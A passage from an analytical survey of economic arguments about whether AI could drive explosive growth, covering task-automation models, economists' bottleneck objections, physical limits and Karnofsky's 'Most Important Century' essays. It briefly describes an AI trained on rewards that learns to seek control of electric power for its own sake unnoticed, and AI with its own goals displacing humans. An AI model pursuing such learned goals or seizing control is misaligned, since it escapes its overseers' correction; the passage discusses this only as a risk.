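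In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, automation starts at zero and takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate. Capital's share of income levels off at about a third even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, because automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them. Steady growth is therefore compatible with two centuries of automation, and AI would have to automate tasks considerably faster than earlier machines did to change the growth rate.

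The same reasoning applies to research. Automating a fixed set of research tasks gives a one-time gain, but with the elasticity of 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks every year is equivalent to increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year. If φ is −2.1, technology then improves by about 1.3% a year (4% divided by 3.1) with no increase in human researchers.

Growth can explode without complete automation. If the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1, output can become infinite while people still do half the tasks in both production and research, provided the returns to technology are high enough. Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter links to another proof, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

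Aghion and colleagues took the pace of automation as given, much as Solow did with technology. Later models are attempts to explain it. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy automates more tasks as it accumulates data and capital. Capital and labor can be complements at any given level of automation, with σ below 1, but the set of automated tasks keeps expanding until capital does almost everything, and output becomes infinite in finite time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another recent model, of a network of innovations, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both results weaken the objection that σ is below 1 today, but they depend on an assumption about how quickly automation spreads.

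### How much automation, and what the models assume

Davidson draws three possible answers from these models to the question of what level of AI would be enough for explosive growth.

One possibility is AI that raises capital's share of income past a tipping point. In a model with an elasticity of exactly 1 and φ at −2, growth accelerates once that share exceeds 0.75 in both production and research, compared with about 0.4 now. Based on recent trends, he thought this was unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by 2100. He gave this answer limited weight because the tipping points disappear when the elasticity can take other values.

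He puts more weight on AI that raises σ above 1, and most on AI that automates tasks very quickly, either by doing them itself or by finding ways to automate them. Overall, he thinks explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in producing goods and services, doing research, and putting new technologies to use, though he doesn't think the AI would have to replace people perfectly.

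Economic growth also increases more when the machines improve faster. In a model by Hanson (2001) that Davidson cites, computers take over all human labor and their productivity doubles every two years, in line with Moore's law. Annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%.

Davidson's question leaves out anything that might slow growth but isn't in the models, such as regulation. The models describe what happens if machines can replace workers at a certain cost or speed, but they don't forecast when machines will be able to do so.

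Some of the models' simplifications make fast growth too easy. In the task model, people whose jobs disappear switch immediately to the remaining tasks, although retraining and moving take time. Most of the models, like Roodman's, also fix the share of output that people reinvest. In the simplest case, cutting reinvestment from 25% to 12.5% of output would reduce the initial growth of capital from 5% to zero.

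Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The task model leaves out the possibility that firms may be able to reorganize their work to avoid a task that machines can't do. In the model, a new task can only lower output because the economy has one more thing to do, but in reality people usually take up new activities because they are worth more than the old ones.

The evidence for the feedback is also limited. The semi-endogenous models that Davidson favors predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor. But the data behind them come from a period when more output didn't produce more workers, so they can't show how the economy would behave if it did.

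## Bottlenecks and other objections from economists

Davidson published eight outside reviews alongside his report. Four reviewers, the economists Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Anton Korinek, took the growth models seriously but gave reasons why real output might not follow them. Gaggl was the most sympathetic and found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable. Jones thought 30% growth very unlikely, and Vollrath put the chance close to zero.

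### When most tasks are nearly free

Economists' main objection is the bottleneck from Aghion and colleagues' task model, which they call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. As people get better at making something, it becomes cheaper and contributes less to total growth. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, uses farming as an example. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent, so even productivity that high hardly affects total output. Computing power per dollar has improved by over 30% a year, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

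Suppose an economy consists of ten equally important tasks, with ten people working on each, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Machines then take over nine of the tasks. Total output depends on how much the machines produce and on what the 90 displaced people do:

| Machine output on each of the nine tasks | Total output if the 90 people stop working | Total output if they all move to the tenth task |
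|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much as before | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 53 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 92 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |

With nine-tenths of the work practically free, output can rise at most tenfold if nobody retrains, or a hundredfold if everybody does. That would still be an enormous gain, but whether it counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise averages 31% a year over 17 years but less than 10% a year over 50.

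Jones and Davidson compared figures for a milder case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of 2/3, got a fourfold rise. Jones didn't say which elasticity he used, but a value of about 0.37 gives his result. Both figures apply if the displaced workers stay idle. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would double, to three times its original level on Jones's figure and eight times on Davidson's. Even an eightfold rise would have to happen within eight years to average 30% a year, so automating half of all tasks probably isn't enough for growth that fast.

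Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated the effect of automating more than half. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Their figures assume unlimited machine labor on the automated tasks and let people move to the rest:

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 0.33 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
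| 5% | 89 times | 36,000 times | 64 million times |
| 10% | 32 times | 3,200 times | 1 million times |
| 25% | 8 times | 128 times | 4,100 times |

They consider a share of 5% to 10% and an elasticity of about 0.7 realistic, which makes the bottleneck look weak. But the elasticity comes partly from studies of how easily capital replaces labor in the United States, and it may be different for tasks that only people can do. Unlimited machine labor is also a generous assumption. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold.

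### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, thinks past automation is evidence against a sudden rise in growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu that *Asterisk* published in June 2023, he points out that machines have already replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators. Growth stayed at about 2% as the displaced workers moved to other jobs and rising wages made it more profitable to automate those jobs too.

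Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and often required expensive changes everywhere else. AI that can do anything a person can do could take over many tasks at once with less reorganization. Firms could also speed up automation by buying more computing power, whereas earlier automation depended on the ingenuity of a limited number of engineers.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that the last tasks matter most. With an elasticity of 0.5, going from 90% to 95% automation multiplies output by as much as automating the first half of all tasks. Suppose machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, and there are enough machines that only the human tasks limit output. Growth is then about 2% in the first year, 4% when half the tasks remain and 23% when a tenth remain. In the steady-growth version of the task model, machines take over a constant fraction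 of the *remaining* tasks, so some tasks always remain for humans. The two assumptions give similar growth at the start, so we can't tell from a century of 2% growth which of them fits AI.

Slow automation could still prevent explosive growth. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation would take so long, because the gap in training computation between economically important AI and full automation is at most about ten orders of magnitude according to existing estimates. They regard 30 to 40 years as the longest plausible transition. They consider robotics the most likely source of delay, since physical work may need far more data and computation than office work.

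### Experiments, materials and energy

Jones also argues that automating a task doesn't guarantee that more machines will produce more of what people want. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a million more of them won't get anyone across town faster, and might cause traffic jams. Large gains in transport would require research into new ways to travel, and research can be delayed too. If an AI needs a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories, it has to wait while people build one. Jones also wrote in 2021 that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. That claim has dated badly, but a new collider would still take years to build.

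Clancy lists other things that take time however much intelligence is available. Crops have to grow, diseases have to progress, and an AI may have to learn some jobs at the pace of an apprentice because nobody has recorded how to do them. Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once. A company could launch dozens of different rockets at the same time instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again the next year. Better experimental design and simulation might also make some tests unnecessary. Running experiments in parallel would help most where researchers know in advance which alternatives to try, and less where each result determines the next question. Besiroglu concedes that the approach may be wasteful.

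Materials and energy could also run short. Korinek suggested in his review that access to energy might limit advanced AI in the short term. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5% of the habitable surface. On those figures, output could grow almost a hundredfold without efficiency gains. The calculation shows that there is room to grow, but it doesn't cover how quickly people could build the power stations.

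They separately estimate how fast an economy could add AI workers. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, computing hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Output could then grow by more than 30% a year without any technological progress if people invested at least a fifth of it, an ordinary rate of saving. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, by the same formula, they would have to invest all of it. Hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, so making up the tenfold difference would take about eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of so much demand on the price of chips.

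As a rough check, they also ask how often growth has met new obstacles in the past. Since farming began, growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude and met one major obstacle, the slowdown in population growth. A standard rule for estimating from so few cases gives a 40% chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the real chance is substantially lower, because specific candidates such as land and energy don't look very restrictive.

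### Replacing equipment, jobs and rules

At 30% a year, income would rise a thousandfold in a little over 25 years. Jones notes that American income per person is only about 100 times the level at which people starve. He also rejects the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before. Growth has risen a hundredfold if the ancient rate was 0.03%, and infinitely if it was zero. He finds it safer to say that history shows growth can rise by about three percentage points.

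Davidson agreed that the size of the ratio depends on uncertain ancient figures and said he now relied on it less. But he noted that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to rule out 3% growth, and that technology had supported far more people as well as making them richer. Jones accepted that he might have overstated his comparison with all of human history. He considered a century of 30% growth practically the same as a singularity, since it would make people 250 billion times richer, but he thought a decade of it more plausible.

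Growth this fast would also make much existing equipment obsolete. Jones asks what would happen to airports, aircraft and pilots if something far better than flying came along. The owners and workers affected would try to block it, as would doctors, lawyers and unionized government employees in their own fields. Most people live in countries that haven't fully adopted existing technology, where consumption is a fifth to a twentieth of the leading countries' level, or even less.

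Clancy expects existing rules to slow things down as well. Drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, and plumbers, accountants and cosmetologists need licenses. Besiroglu thinks the potential profits would put great pressure on governments to change such rules. Restrictions on AI itself would get harder to enforce because the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60% a year.

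Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI would bring military advantage as well as wealth. They cite Britain, which banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home. People still smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s. This is good evidence that people evade such bans, but weaker evidence about how quickly technology spreads despite them, since a delay of several decades could be enough to keep growth below 30%.

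Davidson replies to such objections that a single country would be enough. If one region let AI and robots automate its economy, others would copy it or it would come to dominate world output. A country that started with 1% of world output and grew at 30% a year, while the rest grew at 3%, would produce half of world output after about 20 years. During that time it would need energy, materials and chips, which its neighbors might refuse to sell.

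Firms might also hold back from using AI they can't trust. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that unreliable or misaligned systems could leave people supervising as much as a quarter of all tasks. They think this could plausibly block explosive growth if the elasticity is 1/3.

### What people would want to buy

Vollrath argued that productivity could grow explosively without output doing the same, because people could use the gains to work less. If wages rose by 10% a year, someone who started work at 21 would be four times as well off by 35 and could retire or work 15 hours a week. He therefore put the chance of explosive growth at about 20% for productivity but near zero for output. Davidson replied that if machines did most of the work, people could work less without reducing output. Vollrath agreed in principle but thought this implausible in the next 50 to 100 years, and added that people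 might also want fewer machines.

His second argument is a version of Baumol's. If productivity rises by 50% a year in one half of the economy and 10% in the other, the average is 30%. But people who can afford more refrigerators than they need spend the extra money on vacations instead, and once only a tenth of their income goes to the fast-improving products, the average falls to 14%.

Davidson pointed to the rich to show how much more people could consume. Average world income was roughly $10,000 a year, while some people consumed $1 million worth of goods and services. Bringing everyone up to that level would take 18 years at 30% growth and might not require much new infrastructure. Vollrath thought the example of the world's poor answered his argument well, but the example of the rich did not. Jeff Bezos doesn't own tens of thousands of times as many refrigerators as other people, and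 what he buys is often expensive because it takes so much labor. Jones objected that catching up with the rich is a separate problem from advancing the frontier. Poor countries stay poor largely because of corruption, conflict and insecure property rights, and nobody had explained how AI would solve those problems.

Gaggl made a similar calculation to estimate how long explosive growth might last. He took $4 billion a year, roughly the rise in Bill Gates's wealth between 2017 and 2018, as the most anyone could consume. Raising average income from about $23,000 to that level would take 46 years at 30% growth, compared with about 600 years at 2%. After that, people might want more variety or better health without measured output rising much. His calculation supports a limit on how long explosive growth could last, but gives little reason to think it couldn't start. Vollrath also came to accept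 that demand might not level off until productivity was 100 or 1,000 times higher, and that people would probably always want more health. These concessions are hard to reconcile with his estimate of almost zero.

People may also prefer some services to come from other people. Computers play better chess than any grandmaster, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. They may also prefer human teachers, carers, priests and live musicians. If everyone had this preference, almost all spending would eventually go to services provided by humans. Davidson doubts this, because countries would still want weapons and control of resources, and because a group without the preference could grow much faster than the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI systems might also come to own property and buy things for themselves.

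In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek imagined two islands, one of humans who sell oil and one of AIs that sell wonderful services and whose technology doubles every year. The services are a small part of what humans consume, and energy gets more expensive as the AIs buy more of it. Output on the human island therefore grows slowly, or even falls, while the AI island booms. National accounts treat much of what an AI system uses as an input to production for humans, so the boom might not show up in them. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios. Davidson told Jones that output including the consumption of AIs and robots could plausibly grow at 30% for longer than human consumption could.

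### Adding up the objections

Davidson gives several general reasons to think bottlenecks might not prevent explosive growth. People would have huge incentives to remove them. Large economies have already grown by 10% a year while catching up, and explosive growth, at 30% a year, would be only three times as fast. Some businesses already grow by 30% a year, some biological populations grow even faster, and AI workers could think much faster than humans. The comparison with businesses is weak, because a growing firm can hire workers and buy supplies from the rest of the economy, whereas the world as a whole can't.

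Davidson called the arguments on both sides "inconclusive and inevitably speculative" and said he had spent very little time on them. He tentatively estimated a 25% chance that an unanticipated bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. If one did, he thought growth would probably exceed 5% first.

Erdil and Besiroglu judged nine objections separately, in each case asking whether it would block explosive growth:

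| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely |
| Land, energy and other scarce inputs | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | Unlikely |
| Difficulty of aligning AI | Unlikely |
| Failure of growth to appear in statistics | Unlikely |
| Unexpectedly difficult research | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human services | Very unlikely |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely |
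| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely |

Besiroglu explained in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that increasing returns require only a small contribution from new ideas.

Several unlikely obstacles can add up to a substantial risk. For example, if five independent obstacles each had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true figure is lower than this calculation suggests, because the obstacles share causes. If AI is very good at solving problems, for instance, it can probably get around several of them. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and they regard estimates below 20% as unreasonably low.

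Clancy's estimate was 10% to 20%. Besiroglu's in the debate was 65%, but for an easier target of growth at ten times the past rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than one decisive obstacle, with materials holding back one industry, data another and regulation a third. Industries that escaped these bottlenecks would grow explosively, but their products would become cheap and they would end up making up little of the economy. His argument is persuasive that bottlenecks would cause delay, but it is hard to test because the list of them has no end, and Besiroglu's replies depend just as much on what powerful AI could do. Clancy also distrusts growth models applied so far outside the conditions they describe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) similarly treats Davidson's report and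 Erdil and Besiroglu's paper as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

### Economic models since 2024

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains one of the lowest estimates. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that this would cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. The estimate is for AI like that of the early 2020s, so it doesn't contradict forecasts about machines that can do every job.

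In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), people choose how much to invest in chips, AI software and ordinary capital. As in Davidson's takeoff model, higher output pays for computation that automates more tasks. The model includes bottlenecks between tasks and the costs of expanding investment quickly, but can still produce growth far above any on record.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a very different result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), although their model also automates both production and research. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set the parameters to match the history of American automation. Growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than without the acceleration. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another in both models. A large part of the difference comes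 from the speed of automation. GATE derives it from investment in computing, while Jones and Tonetti base it on past machines, which couldn't do most human work.

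## Physical limits and the "most important century" essays

The economists mostly disagree about whether growth could rise tenfold. In "The Most Important Century", a series published on his blog Cold Takes between June and September 2021, Karnofsky also asked how long growth could continue at its current rate. He concluded that even 2% a year can't plausibly last another ten thousand years.

The thesis of the series has two parts. Karnofsky thinks there is a good chance that people will develop technologies this century that end the time in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events. Whatever takes over, perhaps simulated people or AI with goals of its own, might then build stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He finds it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. He claims almost no originality, and credits conversations with Christiano,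 Carl Shulman and Dario Amodei as well as his colleagues' reports. The essays draw on the growth research to very different degrees:

| Essay | Main claim | Use of the growth research |
|---|---|---|
| *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* | We live very early in a history that may fill the galaxy | None |
| *The Duplicator* | Copying minds would make growth explode | Roodman's curve, and Davidson's account of why acceleration stopped |
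| *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* | Simulated people could be copied, sped up and reset | The Duplicator argument again |
| *This Can't Go On* | Present growth is fast, recent and temporary | Roodman's data and extrapolation |
| *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* | AI that automates science would have the same effect as copying minds | The same feedback loop, with AI in place of people |
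| *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* | The thesis isn't too strange to consider | Roodman's and Davidson's conclusions |
| Three essays on AI forecasts | Such AI will probably arrive this century | Almost none; they rely on computing power and surveys |
| Closing essays | People should be watchful rather than rush to act | None |

### Two percent a year for 8,200 years

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky adapts a calculation from Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He assumes output grows 2% a year, roughly the rate in the most advanced economies, because the faster world rate includes poorer countries catching up. Output then doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would have doubled about 234 times, growing by a factor of about 3 × 10^70.

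The galaxy has fewer atoms than that. A high estimate of its mass is 4.5 trillion suns, or 9 × 10^42 kilograms. Dividing by the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1.67 × 10^−27 kilograms, gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, which is an overestimate because hydrogen is the lightest element. Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. (Karnofsky rounds the number of atoms up to 10^70, which lowers the figure to three.) Ships that left today at the speed of light couldn't reach most of those atoms in time.

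The same arithmetic shows how long other growth rates could last before there was one present-day world economy for every atom:

| Growth | Using the atoms of the Earth (about 10^50) | Using the atoms of the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 5,800 years | 8,100 years |
| 3% a year | 3,900 years | 5,400 years |
| 30% a year | 440 years | 610 years |
| Doubling every year | 170 years | 230 years |
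| Doubling every month | 14 years | 19 years |

In the last three rows the galaxy is out of reach, so the true limit is closer to the Earth's. But the exact limit matters little, because at 2% growth the economy would reach a limit ten times higher only 116 years later, and one a trillion times higher about 1,400 years later.

Energy may limit growth sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation by Tom Murphy, who assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, energy use would equal the sun's whole output in 1,400 years. The galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, so energy use would equal the galaxy's whole output 1,100 years later, or 2,500 years from the start. Economic output could keep growing past this limit only if people kept finding ways to produce more with the same energy.

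If the limit holds, growth as fast as today's can continue for at most about 82 more centuries. This makes the present century one of the 80 or so fastest-growing in all of history, unless civilization repeatedly collapses and regrows, which would allow more fast-growing centuries. Farming began more than 8,200 years ago, so the period of modern growth would be short even by the standards of human history.

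The calculation doesn't show that the period will end in acceleration, or that it will end soon. If the growth rate halved every 500 years, for example, output would rise about 1.6 million-fold in total and never come near the limit. The calculation also gives no reason to single out this century. If the end of present growth were equally likely to fall in any of 82 centuries, the chance for each would be a little over 1%.

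### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky names three ways the present period could end. In stagnation, growth gradually fades as people run out of new ideas and resources, and politics is about dividing what there is. In an explosion, growth speeds up until it reaches physical limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster either prevents growth from ever returning to today's rate or kills everyone. He compares the present to a plane accelerating down a runway while the passengers discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable.

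Explosive growth must also stop, within centuries rather than millennia, so it isn't really an alternative to stagnation. The two scenarios differ in how large the economy gets and how quickly. Karnofsky doesn't think gradual stagnation is the most likely outcome, because the long-run record shows growth speeding up. His argument depends on the disputed reading of economic history as one accelerating trend. The slowdown since the 1960s is at least as strong evidence for stagnation as the previous ten thousand years are against it.

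He thinks science shows the same pattern as output. *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* begins four million years ago, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the time after 1500. He admits that reference books favor the recent past. Most of the people who could have made discoveries also lived recently. By one reader's rough count, more than half of all years of human life fall after 1300. Discovery looks much less concentrated when counted per year of human life, though this fits the theory that more people produce more ideas.

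### Does value need atoms?

Some readers saw no reason why growth should need ever more matter, since people can place a higher value on a better song or drug that takes no more atoms to make. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that this is conceivable but stranger than it looks. Suppose someone invents an experience worth $10^85, about 10^71 times the world's current annual output. A person indifferent to risk who valued their own life at no more than a year of world output would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If there were one such person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, they would probably all die.

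He then imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth a year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. By his figures, 2% growth would produce that much value after 9,150 years. He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, so the correct figure is about 9,000 years. For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better.

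Others proposed information as the true limit. The Bekenstein bound is a physical limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. One reader put it at about 4 × 10^106 bits for the galaxy. If today's economy used a single bit, and output rose in proportion to information, growth of 2% a year would reach the bound after about 12,400 years. That is about 50% longer than the limit based on atoms allows, but still a short time. The same objection applies to the assumption that output rises in proportion to information: even if matter can take only finitely many arrangements, we don't know how valuable the best one is, as the philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out in 2009.

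A further problem is that statisticians measure growth by chaining together comparisons between nearby years. Measured this way, 8,200 years of 2% growth would mean 8,200 small improvements, each judged by people at the time. The gamble requires someone to prefer the final economy to today's at odds of 10^70 to one, but growth measured this way does not. Karnofsky avoids this problem by stipulating that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is really valuable, and he leaves for another time whether measured growth is like that. His limit therefore applies to value in this sense, and measured output could in principle keep rising.

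He concedes that he has no proof that such growth is impossible, but he asks why anyone should expect a trend a couple of centuries old to last another hundred centuries. If people did learn to arrange matter so well, he would expect most of the benefit to come in a fairly sudden leap rather than at 2% a year for thousands of years.

### Why now?

A more damaging reply accepted the calculation but objected that it wouldn't matter for another few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky gives two reasons to think on this scale. Far more people may live in the next few billion years than in the next few generations, so anything that affects them matters a great deal. And someone who had watched the whole history of life would find cars, cranes and aircraft bizarre, which he thinks should make us more open to other strange developments. These reasons to care about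 the distant future don't show that anything will happen soon.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021) that recent trends are evidence against one. He notes that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to a little over half that. Before then, he writes, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations. He adds that many technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient, and that progress in computer hardware had already slowed.

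In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky replied that the growth models he relied on already assume that ideas get harder to find, and that he wasn't predicting huge improvements in every technology. He conceded that if current economic trends were his only evidence, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5% to 10%. Most of his confidence came from evidence about AI. Vinding continued to doubt that hardware would improve fast enough for an explosion driven by computers, which narrows their disagreement to a question that people can check within decades.

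### The Duplicator

*The Duplicator* uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to explain how growth could explode. Karnofsky supposes that anyone can step into the machine and, at some cost, produce a copy with the same memories and skills. A busy chief executive could work at every level of the company, and a leading biologist could follow up every idea she has no time for. The machine's larger effect would be to restore the link between output and population that the demographic transition broke. People could turn output directly into additional skilled adults, instead of waiting twenty years or so for a child to grow up.

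He gives an example with 100 people who each produce one unit a year. Every 10 units pay for one more copy, and the 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. If twice as many people have twice as many ideas, the economy develops like this:

| Year | People | Output with copying | Output if there are always 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 151 | 189 | 122 |
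| 10 | 302 | 607 | 155 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 6,429 | 198 |
| 18 | 8,941 | 404,000 | 229 |

For the first few years the two economies look fairly similar. The example leaves out diminishing returns, so the thousandth idea raises productivity as much as the first. Karnofsky mentions this and relies on Davidson's analysis for the claim that growth would accelerate anyway. He concludes that the economy could double every year or even every month on its way to the physical limits.

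Nobody can build a Duplicator, so the essay on digital people replaces it with detailed simulations of human minds, which people could copy like any other software. That technology also seemed far off, and Karnofsky needed one that might arrive this century.

### PASTA

Karnofsky's candidate was a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many. Developers might train some systems to write papers or design factories, others to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and others to manage the work. He prefers the term to "artificial general intelligence" because PASTA wouldn't have to do everything people can do.

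The growth models don't forecast when machines will be able to replace researchers. Once the forecast is based on a particular technology, PASTA, the date of the growth explosion depends on when someone builds it, and evidence about computing power and AI research becomes relevant. The forecast no longer requires a long-run growth curve, so a skeptic has to dispute more than the curve.

The change also links growth to the danger from AI. Developers who train a system by rewarding results may not know what goals it has learned. Karnofsky imagines a system that is rewarded for gaining control of more electric power, because this usually accompanies useful inventions, and that learns to pursue electric power for its own sake. People might not notice the difference until the system was very capable.

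Automating research alone would probably not cause a singularity, as Aghion and colleagues' model showed. To cause one, PASTA would also have to invent machines that do the physical work, and somebody would have to build them.

Karnofsky came to regard this area as the weakest part of the series. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he asks what would happen if AI could do only 99% of the work. It might design experiments but be unable to run them, or have to wait for results or for regulators. He acknowledges that the remaining 1% could greatly reduce AI's effect, and that he hasn't shown how AI would get around every such obstacle. The experts whose forecasts he cites may also have had a slightly less capable AI in mind.

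In the task model, if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, automating 99% of them has at most the same effect as a 10,000-fold increase in researchers. On Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly research gets harder, an increase of that size would eventually make technology about 20 times better than it would otherwise have been. That would transform the world, but technology would then return to its old rate of growth.

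Karnofsky replies that AI wouldn't need to automate the whole economy. It might be enough to automate the development of better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, which could together produce ever more energy, materials and computing power. This answers the objection that most jobs would remain, since a small sector that supplies itself could grow on its own. But it requires fully automating several heavy industries, which is much more than the name PASTA suggests.

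### The odds against living in a special century

Another reason to doubt the thesis is that almost every century must be less important than some other one. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Karnofsky calls this something close to his own biggest source of past hesitation. He put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15% to 30%. The strength of evidence needed for a figure like 20% depends on where one starts:

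| Starting assumption | Chance for any one century | Factor by which evidence must multiply the odds to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization lasts for billions of years, and all centuries are alike | 1 in 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Past and future together last 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Past and future together last 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |
| A galaxy-wide civilization begins at some point in the next 1,000 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 250 |

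He prefers the last row. If civilization lasts for billions of years, we live at its very beginning, and the centuries in which it leaves the Earth are more likely to be decisive than those long after it has settled the galaxy. Even someone who expects this expansion to take 100,000 years has to accept that we live in an extraordinary era. The reply reduces the burden of proof by a factor of 10,000, but other arguments have to supply the remaining factor of 250, because living in an important era of 1,000 centuries is little evidence that this century is the most important of them.

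Karnofsky adds that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that people have been trying to build AI for less than a century, so their failure so far is weak evidence that it is hard. He uses Roodman's projection and Davidson's report to argue that explosive growth isn't too far outside past experience, but cautions against treating the projection as his main forecast. AI's short history is the most useful of these points. Fast growth is less useful because the twentieth century also had it and didn't bring the transition he describes.

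Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would lead people who really did live in the most important century to conclude that they didn't. But such a rule would be right for everyone else. One reader reminded him that religious groups have announced the end of the existing order many times. Those groups would have found his objection just as persuasive. He answers such comparisons by looking at the quality of the arguments, which is sensible but leaves the general considerations with little influence on the conclusion.

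Critics also found the claim too vague to test. Karnofsky gives no measure of importance for comparing centuries, and says the series would be right in spirit even if some other century mattered more. One critic thought that repeatedly calling the ideas "wild" and "wacky" disarmed readers' skepticism, and that the strangeness was part of the appeal. Another suggested claiming only that AI will be a very big deal, since nobody knows how many later revolutions might be bigger. Karnofsky replied that he gives separate probabilities for the separate claims, and that a milder title would not convey how high he thinks the stakes are. This defends the phrase as a headline, but the claim about all of history remains much harder to support than the forecast of transformative AI.

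### Lock-in and later changes

The claim about billions of years depends on "lock-in", the idea that advanced technology could let those in power keep a society unchanged indefinitely. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky admits he had treated it thinly. Rulers have always died and new generations have brought new values, but simulated people needn't age, and the computer running their world could restore any feature that changed, using spare copies to correct errors. Hanson objected that competition between societies would continue to force change. Karnofsky accepts that it might, unless one power gains a decisive lead, the major powers agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements prove easier to defend than to attack.

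He also says that most of the argument holds without lock-in, because this century could still be the last chance to influence the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something else, even if unpredictable change continued for billions of years afterward. The complete edition of the series includes both essays on weak points as appendices.

Karnofsky has since stopped prioritizing the blog. His later guide, *Cold Takes on AI*, keeps the explosive acceleration of progress as the central point of the series. It concludes from this that the stranger risks of AI are not necessarily long-run problems that people can put off until they have dealt with the short-run ones.

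## Expert surveys and the probabilities the funder's staff gave

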